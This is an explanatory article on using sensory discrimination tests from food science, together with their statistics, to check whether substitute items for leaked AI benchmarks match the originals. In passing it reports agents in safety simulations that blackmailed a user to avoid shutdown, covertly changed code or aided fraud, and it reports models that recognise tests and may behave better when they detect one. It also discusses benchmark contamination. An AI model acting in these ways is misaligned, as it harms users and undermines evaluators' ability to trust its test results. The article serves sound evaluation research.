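# Sensory discrimination tests for checking substitute AI test items

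## Why AI test items are replaced, and what a discrimination test is

A discrimination test checks whether people can tell two similar things apart. Food companies use such tests to find out whether customers will notice a change of recipe. Tasters receive unlabelled samples of the old and new products, and the experimenter counts how often they pick the right one. Some AI researchers have borrowed the method for cases where the questions in an AI test leak and evaluators write replacements. They ask judges to tell the new questions from the old. If the judges cannot, the evaluators have some reason to think that the new questions will serve the same purpose as the old ones, though how good a reason depends on what that purpose was.

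### What a test item is

A test of an AI model, often called a benchmark, consists of items. Each item is a question, task or situation with a way of scoring the model's response. Items that measure capability usually have a right answer. For example, one item in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, requires the model to write code that calculates the number of mangoes in a basket of fruit. Given the phrase "5 apples and 6 oranges" and a total of 19 fruits, the code should return 8. GSM8K contains school-level maths word problems.

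Safety items measure how a model tends to behave. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with a common falsehood, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and a model that repeats these falsehoods scores badly. Other safety items are simulated situations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which models working as autonomous agents blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown, covertly changed code or helped users to commit fraud. Such scenarios need a temptation, because a model may endorse honesty when asked about it and still lie to avoid admitting an error. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) therefore calls for scenarios in which behaving well means giving something up. A replacement for such a scenario has to reproduce the strength of the temptation as well as the setting.

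### Why evaluators replace items

AI test items are replaced mainly because of contamination, which is the presence of the items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the problem to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through the questions and the other after seeing the answer key, so that nobody can tell from the marks which student reasoned.

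*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source language models, lists several ways test items get into training data: web pages that quote test questions, synthetic data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include the test portion. The models' developers scanned their training data for eight-unit runs of text that also occur in a test item, and removed the documents that contained them. They found few matching documents, but such a scan does not catch paraphrases or translations. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that solution fragments and discussions of a question can also remain after the question itself is deleted.

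*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) for leaked test items. Researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, let it keep writing past its answer, and compared the extra text with the rest of the test set. An item counted as leaked only if the extra text contained both the complete question and its reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K. Its version of the fruit-basket exercise even kept the original's misspelling, "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

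The researchers then marked every leaked item wrong and recomputed the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. Its real ability probably lies between those figures, since it could presumably have solved some of the leaked items unaided. To find out how many, an evaluator needs items of the same kind that the model has never seen.

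Test items also become less informative with use. Anthropic explains in its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview that a model trained directly on a safety evaluation may learn to do well only on that evaluation. Developers can produce a similar effect by repeatedly adjusting the training while watching the same evaluation, even if no item enters the training data. Models also come to recognise test scenarios. In October 2025 Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. In the same passage, which the software developer and blogger Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic adds that the suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios. Anthropic therefore assumed that the model suspected a test even when its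 output didn't mention one.

A third reason to replace test items is to have private copies. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public code repositories, and for a time it was a standard measure of coding ability. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on it. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original bug fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. The company asked the field to invest in tests that experts write privately.

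Angulo and colleagues use the word "contamination" more broadly than usual, for five routes by which answers can reach a model, and they argue that a private test set closes only one, the leak of the items themselves. A private question may rest on a published case report that the model has read. It may ask for a prediction of something that had already happened by the time the training data ended, or follow a pattern so common in training that the model can answer without the intended reasoning. A model with web access may also look up the answer during the test. New tests can also be faulty. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

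### Three kinds of substitute

A substitute item is one that an evaluator writes or generates to replace an original item and measure the same thing. Evaluators can make one in several ways, which differ in what the substitute has to resemble.

The evaluator can make a substitute by rewriting a single original, for example by changing the names or numbers or adding a clause that doesn't affect the answer. MaxxBench makes larger changes to 89 programming tasks, altering the requirements or the starting code and updating the reference solutions to match. Each substitute made by rewriting has its own original, so a judge can compare the two directly.

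Alternatively, people write new items to fit the original set as a whole. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) did this for part of TruthfulQA in *Benchmark Inflation* and named the result Retro-Misconceptions. GSM1k is a similar set written to match GSM8K. Haimes and colleagues recommend basing each new entry on an original drawn at random, and they used no language models in the writing, to avoid biasing the results. The new questions have to look like further members of the set, but none needs to closely copy a particular original, so the comparison is between two collections.

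Safety researchers increasingly use AI models to generate test items. In Petri, the tool that Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) updates, an auditing model receives a short written instruction and improvises a conversation of many turns with the model under test. The scenario differs from run to run, so there may be no old item to compare it with. The natural comparison is then with ordinary use of the model, because a model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

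### Two meanings of "match"

The claim that substitute test items match the originals can mean that judges cannot tell the two apart or that models score the same on both. Haimes and colleagues checked for each separately. They showed people three questions, two from TruthfulQA and one of their own, and asked them to find the odd one out. They also gave both sets of questions to models that predate TruthfulQA, reasoning that a model that could not have seen either set should do equally well on both.

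The second claim, score equivalence, is that models score the same on substitutes as on originals, within a stated margin, when neither set has leaked. The condition about leaks matters because evaluators are often looking for a gap in scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that two current models scored lower on the MaxxBench versions of 89 tasks than on the originals, with one falling from 75.8% to 62.5% and the other from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper takes this as a sign that the models have overfitted to familiar tasks. That may well be right, but these scores alone cannot rule out that the altered tasks were simply harder.

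The obvious remedy is to try both sets on models that have seen neither, but such models are hard to find. A model that predates a benchmark is almost certain to be weaker than current ones, and it may no longer be available. Haimes and colleagues think that comparing scores and adding a simple human check would probably be enough if evaluators had many uncontaminated models of varying ability. Without those models, evaluators rely more on judges.

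Discrimination tests are convenient because human judges are available at any time and have no training data to worry about. Much of what makes a question hard is also visible in its topic, wording and number of steps, so a careful reader who cannot tell new questions from old has at least ruled out gross differences. But questions that seem to come from the same source can still differ in difficulty. The same teacher could have written a worksheet that asks for 48 ÷ 6 and one that asks for 48 ÷ 7, but a class will not do equally well on them. Judges can also detect differences that don't affect difficulty, such as British spelling, which might identify every substitute in a set without changing any scores.

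Petri's developers had a similar problem with scenarios. They rewrote the instructions and added a filter for implausible behaviour to make the simulations feel more like real use. Claude models then showed signs of recognising a test much less often (a median relative drop of 47.3%), but several models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found a likely explanation, which was that the temptation now came later, amid mundane material, and some models had missed it. If so, the more realistic scenarios no longer presented those models with the problem the researchers wanted to study.

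### The test that food makers use

The question is simpler in food science, where perception itself is what matters. *A personal history of sensory science* (Heymann, 2019) gives the typical example of a company that wants to change the sweetener in a soda without consumers noticing. If nobody can tell the difference, the company has succeeded. An AI evaluator, by contrast, uses perception as a proxy for the scores that models would get.

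The best-known methods come from the drinks industry. In the triangle test, the taster receives three samples, two of them identical, and picks the odd one. In the duo-trio test, the taster receives a labelled reference and says which of two other samples matches it. Heymann credits the triangle test to Seagram's distillery in Louisville, Kentucky, in 1941 and, independently, to the Carlsberg brewery in Copenhagen in 1943. David Peryam devised the duo-trio test at Seagram's, also in 1941. The Danish date is in doubt, since the entry *triangular taste test* in The Oxford Companion to Beer (2012) says Carlsberg first used the method in 1923 and commonly used it by the mid-1930s. The accounts that Heymann cites appeared in 1946 and 1950.

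By then the methods had spread well beyond brewing. The US Department of Agriculture held a conference on taste panels in January 1950. Its bulletin, *Sensory Methods for Measuring Differences in Food Quality* (Dawson and Harris, 1951), explains the triangle test and its main statistical feature, which is that someone who picks at random will be right one time in three. Statisticians call this probability the chance rate. For the duo-trio test it is one in two.

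The purpose of these tests has changed little. *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis* (2025), from the international standards body ASTM, sets out the duo-trio procedure. It covers changes in ingredients, processing, packaging, handling or storage, and can be used to show either that a difference is perceivable or that it is not. Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010), in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, add that these tests are for products similar enough that people could confuse them.

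### Null hypothesis, false alarm and miss

A count of correct answers means little without knowing how many guessing would produce, because guessers are sometimes right. The statistician Ronald Fisher explained this reasoning in 1935 using the example of a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. She receives eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and knows how many there are of each. If she is only guessing, she has a 1 in 70 chance of sorting all eight correctly, so success would be fairly strong evidence that she can taste a difference.

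The assumption that she is guessing is the null hypothesis, the claim that an experiment sets out to disprove. In the usual discrimination test, the null hypothesis is that the assessors (the people or programs making the judgements) cannot tell the samples apart. Fisher held that an experiment can disprove a null hypothesis but never prove it.

The experimenter decides in advance how unlikely a result must be under pure guessing to count as evidence of a difference. This threshold, called the significance level, is commonly 5%. Suppose 30 assessors each do one triangle test. If they all guess, they will get 10 correct answers on average, 14 or more about 9% of the time, and 15 or more about 4% of the time. At the 5% level, the experimenter therefore needs at least 15 correct answers to declare a difference.

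This procedure can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a significant result when nobody can in fact tell the samples apart, and the significance level caps how often it happens. A miss is a real difference that the test fails to pick up. The significance level puts no such cap on misses, which become more common when the difference is small or the assessors are few. (Wichchukit and O'Mahony use the same two words for an assessor's single answers: a taster who reports rancidity in a fresh sample gives a false alarm. The statistical sense concerns the verdict on the whole experiment.)

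A false alarm is mostly a nuisance for someone replacing test items, because they end up rewriting good questions. After a miss, they accept a set that assessors could have distinguished from the original.

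## How the triangle, duo-trio and same-different tests are run on food and on test items

Tasters can pick out a new recipe without tasting any difference if it always sits in the left-hand cup or is served slightly warmer. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and ASTM therefore publish detailed rules for discrimination tests. Most of these rules carry over easily to written questions, but the rule that samples of the same product must be alike is harder to apply.

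### The triangle test

Suppose a dairy wants to know whether people can tell its usual flavoured milk (A) from a cheaper version (B). In a triangle test, each assessor gets three cups in one of six orders: AAB, ABA, BAA, ABB, BAB or BBA.

The current international standard, ISO's *Sensory analysis — Methodology — Triangle test* (2021), extended the method beyond food and drink. ISO tells experimenters to use each of the six serving orders once in every group of six assessors, so that each milk is the odd one equally often and the odd cup is equally often first, second or third.

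The experimenter fills the cups out of the assessors' sight, with the same amount of milk at the same temperature, and labels them with random three-digit numbers. If the milks differ in colour but the dairy cares only about taste, dim or coloured lighting can hide the difference. Assessors work without talking to each other. They taste the cups in the order given and can usually go back to one before they answer, but they can't change an answer after moving on to another set.

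An answer is correct if the assessor picks the cup that differs from the other two, whatever the reason. Assessors may not answer "no difference", so an assessor who notices none picks a cup at random and notes that it was a guess. This keeps the chance of guessing correctly at one in three. If unsure assessors could abstain, the experimenter would not know how many lucky guesses to expect. The experimenter also doesn't ask afterwards which milk the assessor preferred or how big the difference was, because the choice just made could influence the reply.

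According to ISO, a test for a difference usually needs 24 to 30 assessors, and a test to show that two products are similar needs about 60. If only ten people are available, each can judge three sets of cups. The experimenter may treat the 30 answers as independent when testing for a difference, but not when testing for similarity.

ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis—Triangle Test* (2025) limits the test to homogeneous products and excludes those that tire the senses too much, leave a strong aftertaste or dull the taster's response to the next sample. If people can often distinguish two samples of the same product, ASTM suggests another method, such as having trained tasters describe each sample.

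### The duo-trio test

In the duo-trio test the assessor tastes the labelled reference first and then says which of the two coded cups matches it.

ISO's *Sensory analysis — Methodology — Duo-trio test* (2026), the newest edition of the standard, describes two forms of the test. If the assessors already know one of the products, such as the dairy's usual milk, that product is always the reference, and only the order of the coded cups changes (AB or BA). If neither product is more familiar, A is the reference for half the assessors and B for the other half, which makes four arrangements.

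The experimenter may instead ask which cup *differs* from the reference. ISO warns that assessors who are used to picking the odd sample in triangle tests may get confused and give more wrong answers when they have to pick the matching one.

Assessors find this test easier than the triangle test, but each answer provides less information because a guess is more likely to be right. Panels are therefore typically larger, with 32 to 36 people to find a difference and about 72 to show similarity.

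### The same-different test

In the same-different test, the assessor tastes two samples and says whether they are the same or different. The pair may match (AA or BB) or not (AB or BA). ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Same-Different Test* (2025) also allows a version in which each assessor judges one matched and one unmatched pair, preferably with a break between them.

If half the pairs match, a guesser will be right half the time. But the share of correct answers can mislead, because assessors have to decide how big a difference must be before they answer "different". A cautious assessor may say "same" to nearly everything, a form of response bias. The experimenter therefore compares how often assessors say "different" about unmatched pairs with how often they say it about matched ones.

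The same-different test is less tiring than the triangle and duo-trio tests because assessors try two samples instead of three. It also works where there is only room for two, such as when an assessor tries a different cream on each hand. ASTM International's standard covers using the test to find differences, but not to test for similarity.

### Related tests

In the related 2-AFC and 3-AFC tests (two- and three-alternative forced choice), the experimenter names a quality and asks which sample has more of it. Marques, Correia and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Sensory Characterization Techniques*, also call the two-sample version a directional paired comparison. The dairy could use this version to ask which of two milks is sweeter, but it would first need to know that sweetness was the likely difference.

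In the tetrad test, the assessor sorts four samples, two of each kind, into two pairs. Any one sample has three possible partners and only one is right, so the chance rate is one in three, as in the triangle test. ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis—Tetrad Test* (2024) rates it as statistically more efficient than the triangle and duo-trio tests. The fourth sample makes it less suitable for products that tire the senses.

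| Test | What the assessor receives | Task | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | Two samples of one kind, one of the other | Pick the odd one | 1/3 |
| Duo-trio | A labelled reference and one sample of each kind | Pick the one that matches the reference | 1/2 |
| Same-different | Two samples | Say "same" or "different" | 1/2, if half the pairs match |
| 2-AFC | One sample of each kind | Pick the one with more of a named quality | 1/2 |
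| 3-AFC | Two samples of one kind, one of the other | Pick the one with most of a named quality | 1/3 |
| Tetrad | Two samples of each kind | Sort them into two pairs | 1/3 |
| Odd one out of five | Four samples of one kind, one of the other | Pick the odd one | 1/5 |

### From cups to questions

To see how the tests work on written items, imagine a school-level maths test that has leaked. These are two of its questions and two possible substitutes:

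- Notebooks (original): Maya buys 3 notebooks at £4 each and pays with a £20 note. How much change does she get?
- Bus (original): A bus is carrying 18 people. At the next stop 5 get off and 9 get on. How many people are on the bus now?
- Rolls (substitute, new): A baker makes 40 rolls and sells 4 bags of 6. How many rolls are left?
- Mugs (substitute, a rewrite of Notebooks): Omar buys 6 mugs at £7 each and pays with a £50 note. How much change does he get?

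For a triangle test, the evaluator could show a judge three questions, Notebooks, Bus and Rolls, and ask which one comes from a different set. The correct answer is Rolls, and a guesser has a one in three chance of choosing it. The evaluator puts all three questions in the same font and layout, removes anything that identifies their source, varies their order and requires the judge to answer.

The judge's task is harder than the taster's. The taster can look for a match, because two of the three cups contain the same milk, but these questions are all different, so the judge has to work out what Notebooks and Bus have in common that Rolls lacks.

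A duo-trio test could use Notebooks as the reference, and the judge would decide whether Bus or Rolls comes from the same set. The correct answer is Bus, but a thoughtful judge might choose Rolls because it requires the same steps as Notebooks, multiplying and then subtracting. A single question is a poor guide to a whole set, so a page of ten or twenty originals would make a better reference.

The evaluator can't avoid this problem by including an exact copy of the reference, as a food scientist would. Judges could match the two identical texts by comparing them word for word. They would get every answer right even if the substitute differed only in a name, and the evaluator wouldn't learn whether the change mattered.

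With a rewritten question such as Mugs, it makes more sense to ask judges which version is the rewrite. The judge sees Notebooks and Mugs side by side, knows that one is a rewrite of the other, and looks for signs of rewriting such as an unlikely price or a clumsy sentence. This is a 2-AFC test with a chance rate of one half. If judges do no better than chance, they have found no trace of the rewriting, though the rewriting may still have changed the question's difficulty.

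The same-different test shows most clearly that the wording of the task matters. If the evaluator asks whether two questions come from the same set, the right answer is "same" for Notebooks and Bus and "different" for Notebooks and Rolls. If the evaluator asks instead whether the two questions test the same thing, both answers can reverse. Notebooks and Rolls both require a multiplication followed by a subtraction, so "same" is a reasonable answer. Bus requires no multiplication, so it is arguably different from Notebooks.

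An evaluator who wants to replace a leaked test mostly cares whether the new items test the same thing as the old ones, but judges' answers to that question are the hardest to score. The evaluator knows which set each item came from and which version is the rewrite, so can mark answers to those questions right or wrong. Whether two items test the same thing is a matter of judgement, and there is no record to check, as there is with a food's batch number. One teacher might group Notebooks and Rolls because of the arithmetic, while another might separate them because only Notebooks requires the pupil to know what change is. The evaluator can measure how far judges agree or compare their answers with an expert's classification.

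### Variety within a set

Two cups of milk from one batch should be identical apart from small differences in pouring, but two original test questions differ by design, because a test that repeated one question would be of little use. The judge in a triangle test of questions will therefore always find differences. The test measures whether the difference between the original and substitute sets stands out against the variety within each.

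This is a poor use of the method by the standards' criteria. ISO restricts the triangle test to homogeneous products, and anyone can tell Notebooks from Bus. ASTM International's standard for the same-different test lists pizza slices and chocolate chip cookies as unsuitable products, because differences between servings can look like differences between recipes.

Food scientists can make a variable product more uniform by preparing it carefully. *A methodological review in sensory analyses of chicken meat* (Tura, Gagliano and colleagues, 2024) lists studies that cut the meat into cubes of a set size and cooked it to a set internal temperature. In *Flavonoid-Rich Extracts from Lemon and Orange By-Products*, Dellapina, Poli and colleagues (2025) used the triangle test on cookies. They flattened the dough to about half a centimetre, cut it into portions of about 10.5 grams and baked every batch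 for the same time. Their 23 assessors found no significant difference between plain cookies and ones containing citrus extracts. The researchers concluded that they had masked any bitterness, although ISO usually calls for about 60 assessors to show similarity.

An evaluator can similarly compare only questions that match in topic, length and number of steps, which makes small differences in style easier to see. But a matched comparison can't show whether the substitutes as a whole cover the right topics in the right proportions.

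The triangle test is still useful when the questions vary. If the evaluator draws every question at random and the two sets are alike, nothing in a question shows which set it came from, so judges will be right one time in three on average, however varied the questions are. But variety can hide a real difference between the sets.

For example, suppose that half the questions in each set are about shopping and half are about transport, and that every substitute is also slightly stilted. A judge notices the stilted wording only if all three questions share a topic. Otherwise the judge picks the question whose topic differs from the other two. All three share a topic a quarter of the time, and the judge is then always right. The rest of the time the choice is no better than a guess. The overall share of correct answers is

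1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2.

If all the questions had been about shopping, the same judge would have been right every time.

It also matters whether a triangle contains two originals or two substitutes. Suppose now that the originals are half shopping and half transport, but the evaluator has written only shopping questions as substitutes. The judge again goes by topic and guesses when all three match. The judge will be right two-thirds of the time when the triangle has two substitutes, but only one-third of the time, which is no better than guessing, when it has two originals. This is because, with two originals, the question that stands out is often a transport question, and the judge picks it even though it is an original. A test that always uses two originals and one substitute, as Haimes and colleagues' did, can therefore miss that a set of substitutes is too narrow. This is a good reason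 to use all six orders.

Variety among the questions can also create a false difference if every judge sees the same three. Thirty judges might all pick a question about a bus as the odd one out because the other two are about shopping. If the bus question is the substitute, the evaluator will record 30 correct answers out of 30, even if many of the originals are also about buses. The evaluator can avoid this by drawing new questions for each judge.

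The same thing happens with food when the experimenter compares a single batch of each product. In ESN's *Guidelines for Consumer Testing*, the Italian food researcher Fiorella Sinesio warns that triangle tests on products with variable ingredients often produce false significant results. Tasters may correctly detect a difference between the two batches, but two batches of the old recipe might have differed just as much.

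### The degree-of-difference test

Food scientists use the degree-of-difference test for products that vary from sample to sample. Assessors rate how different two samples are, and some of the pairs come from the same product. The ratings for those pairs show how much difference is normal. Aust and colleagues introduced the test in 1985 and tried it on devilled ham, chilli sausage, pizza and Vienna sausage.

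Nottingham, in *Getting value out of your sensory testing*, gives an example of why the baseline is necessary. Thirty panellists rated how different several coded beers were from a known control, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 9 (very large difference). One of the coded beers was the control itself, yet the panellists gave it an average rating of nearly 2. Two other beers scored about 2.7 and a little over 4. Without the hidden control, the beer that scored 2.7 would have seemed almost 3 points different from the control, when it was really less than 1 point above the baseline.

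The original design used two production lots of the usual product (C1 and C2) and one lot of the new product (T). Assessors compared C1 with itself, with C2 and with T. Pecore, Stoer and colleagues (2006), in *Degree of difference testing*, found that this design may fail to detect that T lies outside the normal range if C1 happens to resemble T more than C2 does. They dropped the comparison of C1 with itself and had assessors compare T with both control lots, using the difference between C1 and C2 as the baseline.

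Another version in ESN's guidelines adds a second lot of the new product. Assessors then rate six pairs: the two old lots against each other, the two new lots against each other, and each old lot against each new one.

This design would work well for test items. The evaluator would use random batches of questions as the lots, perhaps two batches of ten originals and two of ten substitutes, and ask judges to rate how different the batches in each pair are. Drawing new batches for each judge would keep one unusual batch from determining the result.

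Suppose judges rate two batches of originals 3.0 points apart on average. If they rate originals and substitutes 3.1 points apart, the substitutes differ from the originals about as much as the originals differ from each other. A rating of 5.0 would show a clear gap between substitutes and originals. If judges rate two batches of substitutes only 1.5 points apart, the substitutes are probably too similar to each other, as they would be if an evaluator had written fifty variations on buying stationery.

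Ratings can also cover single qualities. Nottingham suggests scales with the control in the middle, "less" on one side and "more" on the other. An evaluator could use such a scale to rate whether each batch of substitutes looks easier or harder than the originals. This comes closer to score equivalence than a general rating does, though it still depends on people being able to judge what will be hard for models.

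Another possibility is the "A"–"not A" test, in which assessors get to know product A and then say whether each new sample is A. BSI's *Sensory analysis* recommends it for samples that are difficult to reproduce identically. For test items, a judge could read a large batch of original questions and then decide whether each new one belongs with them. But BSI rejects this test as a way of showing that two products are similar enough to interchange, because each assessor judges the same products repeatedly and the usual statistics for similarity don't allow for that.

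### Which comparison suits which substitute

When a substitute is made by rewriting one original, a 2-AFC test can show whether the rewriting is visible, and people who know the subject can say whether both versions require the same steps. A triangle test would be a mistake here. Of Notebooks, Mugs and Rolls, Notebooks is the odd one out by origin, since the other two are substitutes. But almost any sensible judge would pick Rolls, because Mugs is Notebooks with the details changed. The better the rewrite, the more often the judge's answer would be scored as wrong.

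A triangle test with randomly drawn questions and a duo-trio test with a page of originals as the reference are both suitable for new items written to fit a whole set, as with Retro-Misconceptions and GSM1k. The degree-of-difference test is probably better when the sets are very varied, or when the evaluator is worried about coverage as well as style.

When an AI model generates new scenarios, as in Petri, the evaluator can pair a transcript of a test with a transcript of ordinary use and ask which is the test. This is a 2-AFC test of realism, in which guessing is right half the time. It can't show whether the scenario still contains the temptation the researchers wanted to study, because most ordinary conversations contain none. Someone has to check for that separately.

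## From the share of correct answers to the size of a difference

Suppose 42% of the answers in a triangle test are correct. Guessing would give 33%, so the assessors probably noticed a difference, but the figure doesn't show how large it is. It also isn't obvious how 42% in a triangle test compares with 58% in a duo-trio test, where guessing would give 50%. Wichchukit and O'Mahony point out that statistical significance depends on the number of tests as well as the size of the difference, so it is not enough to answer either question.

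Sensory scientists convert the share of correct answers into the size of a difference in two ways. The guessing model estimates how many assessors can detect the difference, and the Thurstonian model estimates how far apart the two products seem.

### The guessing model

The guessing model divides assessors into discriminators, who always detect the difference and answer correctly, and guessers, who never detect it. If p_d is the proportion of discriminators and p_g is the chance rate, the discriminators contribute p_d to the share of correct answers and the guessers contribute (1 − p_d) × p_g. The total share, p_c, is therefore

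p_c = p_g + p_d(1 − p_g),

which rearranges to

p_d = (p_c − p_g) / (1 − p_g).

For 42% correct in a triangle test, p_d is (0.42 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 0.13. On this interpretation, 13 of every 100 assessors tasted the difference and 87 guessed, 29 of them correctly.

The result is easy to explain to a manager, and the model remains popular. *Large sensory analysis of vegetables from conventional, organic and no-till practices* (2024) uses it for triangle tests and defends it as realistic because consumers differ in how well they detect things. Consumers do differ, but that doesn't mean each of them detects a given difference either every time or never. Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, a guide to a widely used software package, calls that assumption hardly ever plausible. He thinks it more likely that everyone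 has some probability of noticing the difference, and that this probability varies from person to person.

A wine experiment in *Divergence in wine characteristics produced by wild and domesticated strains* allows a rough check. Sixty-five people did the same triangle test six times, comparing a wine made with a wine yeast and one made with a laboratory yeast, and they were right 42% of the time. If 13% had always been able to tell the wines apart and the rest had guessed, eight or nine people should have scored six out of six. If everyone had the same 42% chance on each attempt, probably nobody would have. The scores roughly followed the second pattern, which suggests that the tasters were about equally skilled and each noticed the difference only some of the time.

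### Distance in units of noise

The Thurstonian model is named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published its main ideas in 1927. It starts from the fact that the same sample doesn't always seem the same, because saliva dilutes it, the tongue adapts and the memory of the previous cup fades. If someone tastes one milk many times and notes how sweet it seems each time, the values will spread around an average. The model assumes that these values form a bell curve (a normal distribution), and that a second milk produces a curve of the same width around a different average.

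d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes each curve's width. Wichchukit and O'Mahony trace it to the signal-to-noise ratio that engineers used for radar. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and nobody can do better than chance. When it is 1, they overlap heavily, so the sweeter milk often seems less sweet.

The 2-AFC test gives the simplest formula. The assessor knows that the difference is in sweetness and picks whichever cup seems sweeter. The answer is correct if the sweeter milk's value happens to be higher than the other's. The gap between the two values is d′ on average, and because both values are noisy, its standard deviation is √2. The probability that the gap is above zero is

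p_c = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For d′ = 1 this is Φ(0.71), or 76%. A function like this, which converts d′ into the expected share of correct answers, is called a psychometric function. Each test has its own, because assessors in different tests use their impressions differently.

### Picking the strongest and comparing distances

In the 3-AFC test, the assessor again picks the cup that seems strongest and is right if the odd cup's value exceeds the other two. In a triangle test, the assessor doesn't know whether the odd cup is sweeter, less sweet or different in some other way. According to the model, the assessor finds the two cups that seem most alike and picks the third.

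Suppose the cups contain A, A and B, where B is the sweeter milk, and on this occasion an assessor perceives their sweetness as 4.0, 5.5 and 6.5. If asked for the sweetest cup, the assessor correctly picks B. If asked for the odd one out, the same assessor wrongly picks the cup at 4.0, because 5.5 and 6.5 are the closest pair.

The triangle test has no short formula. For each possible gap between the two matching cups, the calculation finds the probability that the third cup lies further than that from both, above or below. It then averages these probabilities, weighting each by how often its gap occurs.

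In the duo-trio test, the assessor picks the cup whose value is closer to the reference. If B is the sweeter milk and A is the reference, this can produce a correct answer in two ways. Either B seems sweeter than the coded cup of A, as it should, and the reference falls below the midpoint between them, or B seems less sweet and the reference falls above the midpoint. Adding the two probabilities gives

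p_c = 1 − Φ(d′/√2) − Φ(d′/√6) + 2Φ(d′/√2)Φ(d′/√6).

For d′ = 1, about 50% of all answers are correct in the first way and about 8% are correct in the second way, because two errors cancel out. The total is 58%.

| d′ | 2-AFC | 3-AFC | Duo-trio | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 48.3% | 52.2% | 35.6% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 63.4% | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 86.6% | 74.7% | 60.5% |

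So 42% in a triangle test and 58% in a duo-trio test both indicate a d′ of about 1.

The same figures show another problem with p_d, which is that it depends on the test used. For d′ = 1, the guessing model would give 52% discriminators in the 2-AFC test, 45% in the 3-AFC test, 16% in the duo-trio test and 13% in the triangle test, although the milks and the tasters' sensitivity are the same. This matters when an evaluator sets a limit on how large a difference to accept. Christensen calculates that a limit of 20% discriminators corresponds to a d′ of 1.29 in the triangle test; in the 3-AFC test, the same limit corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.45.

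The Thurstonian model can also correct for response bias in the same-different test. Suppose two assessors have the same d′ of 0.94, but one requires a bigger gap before saying "different". That assessor says it for 10% of matched pairs and 17% of unmatched ones, while the other says it for about 30% and 40%. The experimenter can work out the required gap and d′ from each assessor's two rates, and will get the same d′ for both assessors.

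### The paradox of discriminatory nondiscriminators

Before food scientists worked with decision rules, they were puzzled that some assessors who picked the wrong cup as the odd one out in a triangle test did better than chance at picking the strongest of the same three cups. The statistician N. T. Gridgeman called this the paradox of discriminatory nondiscriminators in 1970. It is a paradox only under the guessing model, which assumes that anyone who fails the triangle test was guessing and so should find the strongest cup one time in three.

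The Dutch psychologist Jan Frijters resolved this paradox in 1979. The obituary *Jan E.R. Frijters (1947–2022)* (Schifferstein, 2022) summarises his explanation. Both tasks have a chance rate of one in three, but picking the strongest is easier because the assessor knows the direction in which the target differs. The assessor who perceived 4.0, 5.5 and 6.5 is a discriminatory nondiscriminator. Such cases are common under the Thurstonian model. If d′ is 1 and assessors answer both questions from the same impressions, about 46% of those who fail the triangle test will still correctly pick the strongest cup.

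Frijters (1980), in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, then tested the explanation on smell. Eighteen employees of a poultry research institute sniffed sets of three paper strips dipped in linalyl acetate, a scented liquid. Each set combined a standard concentration with one of six others. On separate occasions, the participants picked the odd strip, the strongest and the weakest. With the highest concentration, two groups of nine found the odd strip 59% and 56% of the time, while participants found the strongest 78% of the time and the weakest 72%. Under the guessing model, these results would mean that more participants could tell the strips apart for some questions than for others. The appropriate formulas converted the four results to d′ values of 1.94, 1.75, 1.55 and 1.32.

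Those values differ, and each comes from only 54 answers. Frijters relied instead on how d′ rose across all six concentrations. The slopes for the different instructions ranged from 3.36 to 4.01, and he found no significant difference between the odd-strip task and the other two. With 18 people, that doesn't prove the slopes are equal, but they are close enough that one underlying distance explains the results much better than a changing number of discriminators.

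*Preference can be more powerful than detection of oddity as a test of discriminability* (1992) later reported the same pattern with water. People who received two samples of distilled water and one of tap water chose the tap water as their favourite more consistently than they identified it as the odd one out. Under the guessing model, the opposite should happen, because people who notice no difference will choose a favourite at random and those who notice one may still disagree about which water is nicer. Frijters's model gave a d′ of about 1.5 for both tasks. Geelhoed, MacRae and Ennis repeated the experiment with extra conditions in *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity* (1994). When they gave the preference task the same decision structure as the triangle test, its advantage disappeared. This makes it unlikely that people are simply more sensitive when they think about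 what they like.

The wording of the question can affect the share of correct answers as much as the quality of the substitutes does. Suppose substitutes tend to be wordier than originals, with a d′ of 1. Judges who see two originals and a substitute and are asked to find the odd one out will be right about 42% of the time. If the evaluator asks for the wordiest item instead, the judges will be right 63% of the time. But the evaluator can only ask that question after guessing that wordiness is how substitutes differ.

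### Why small differences barely show

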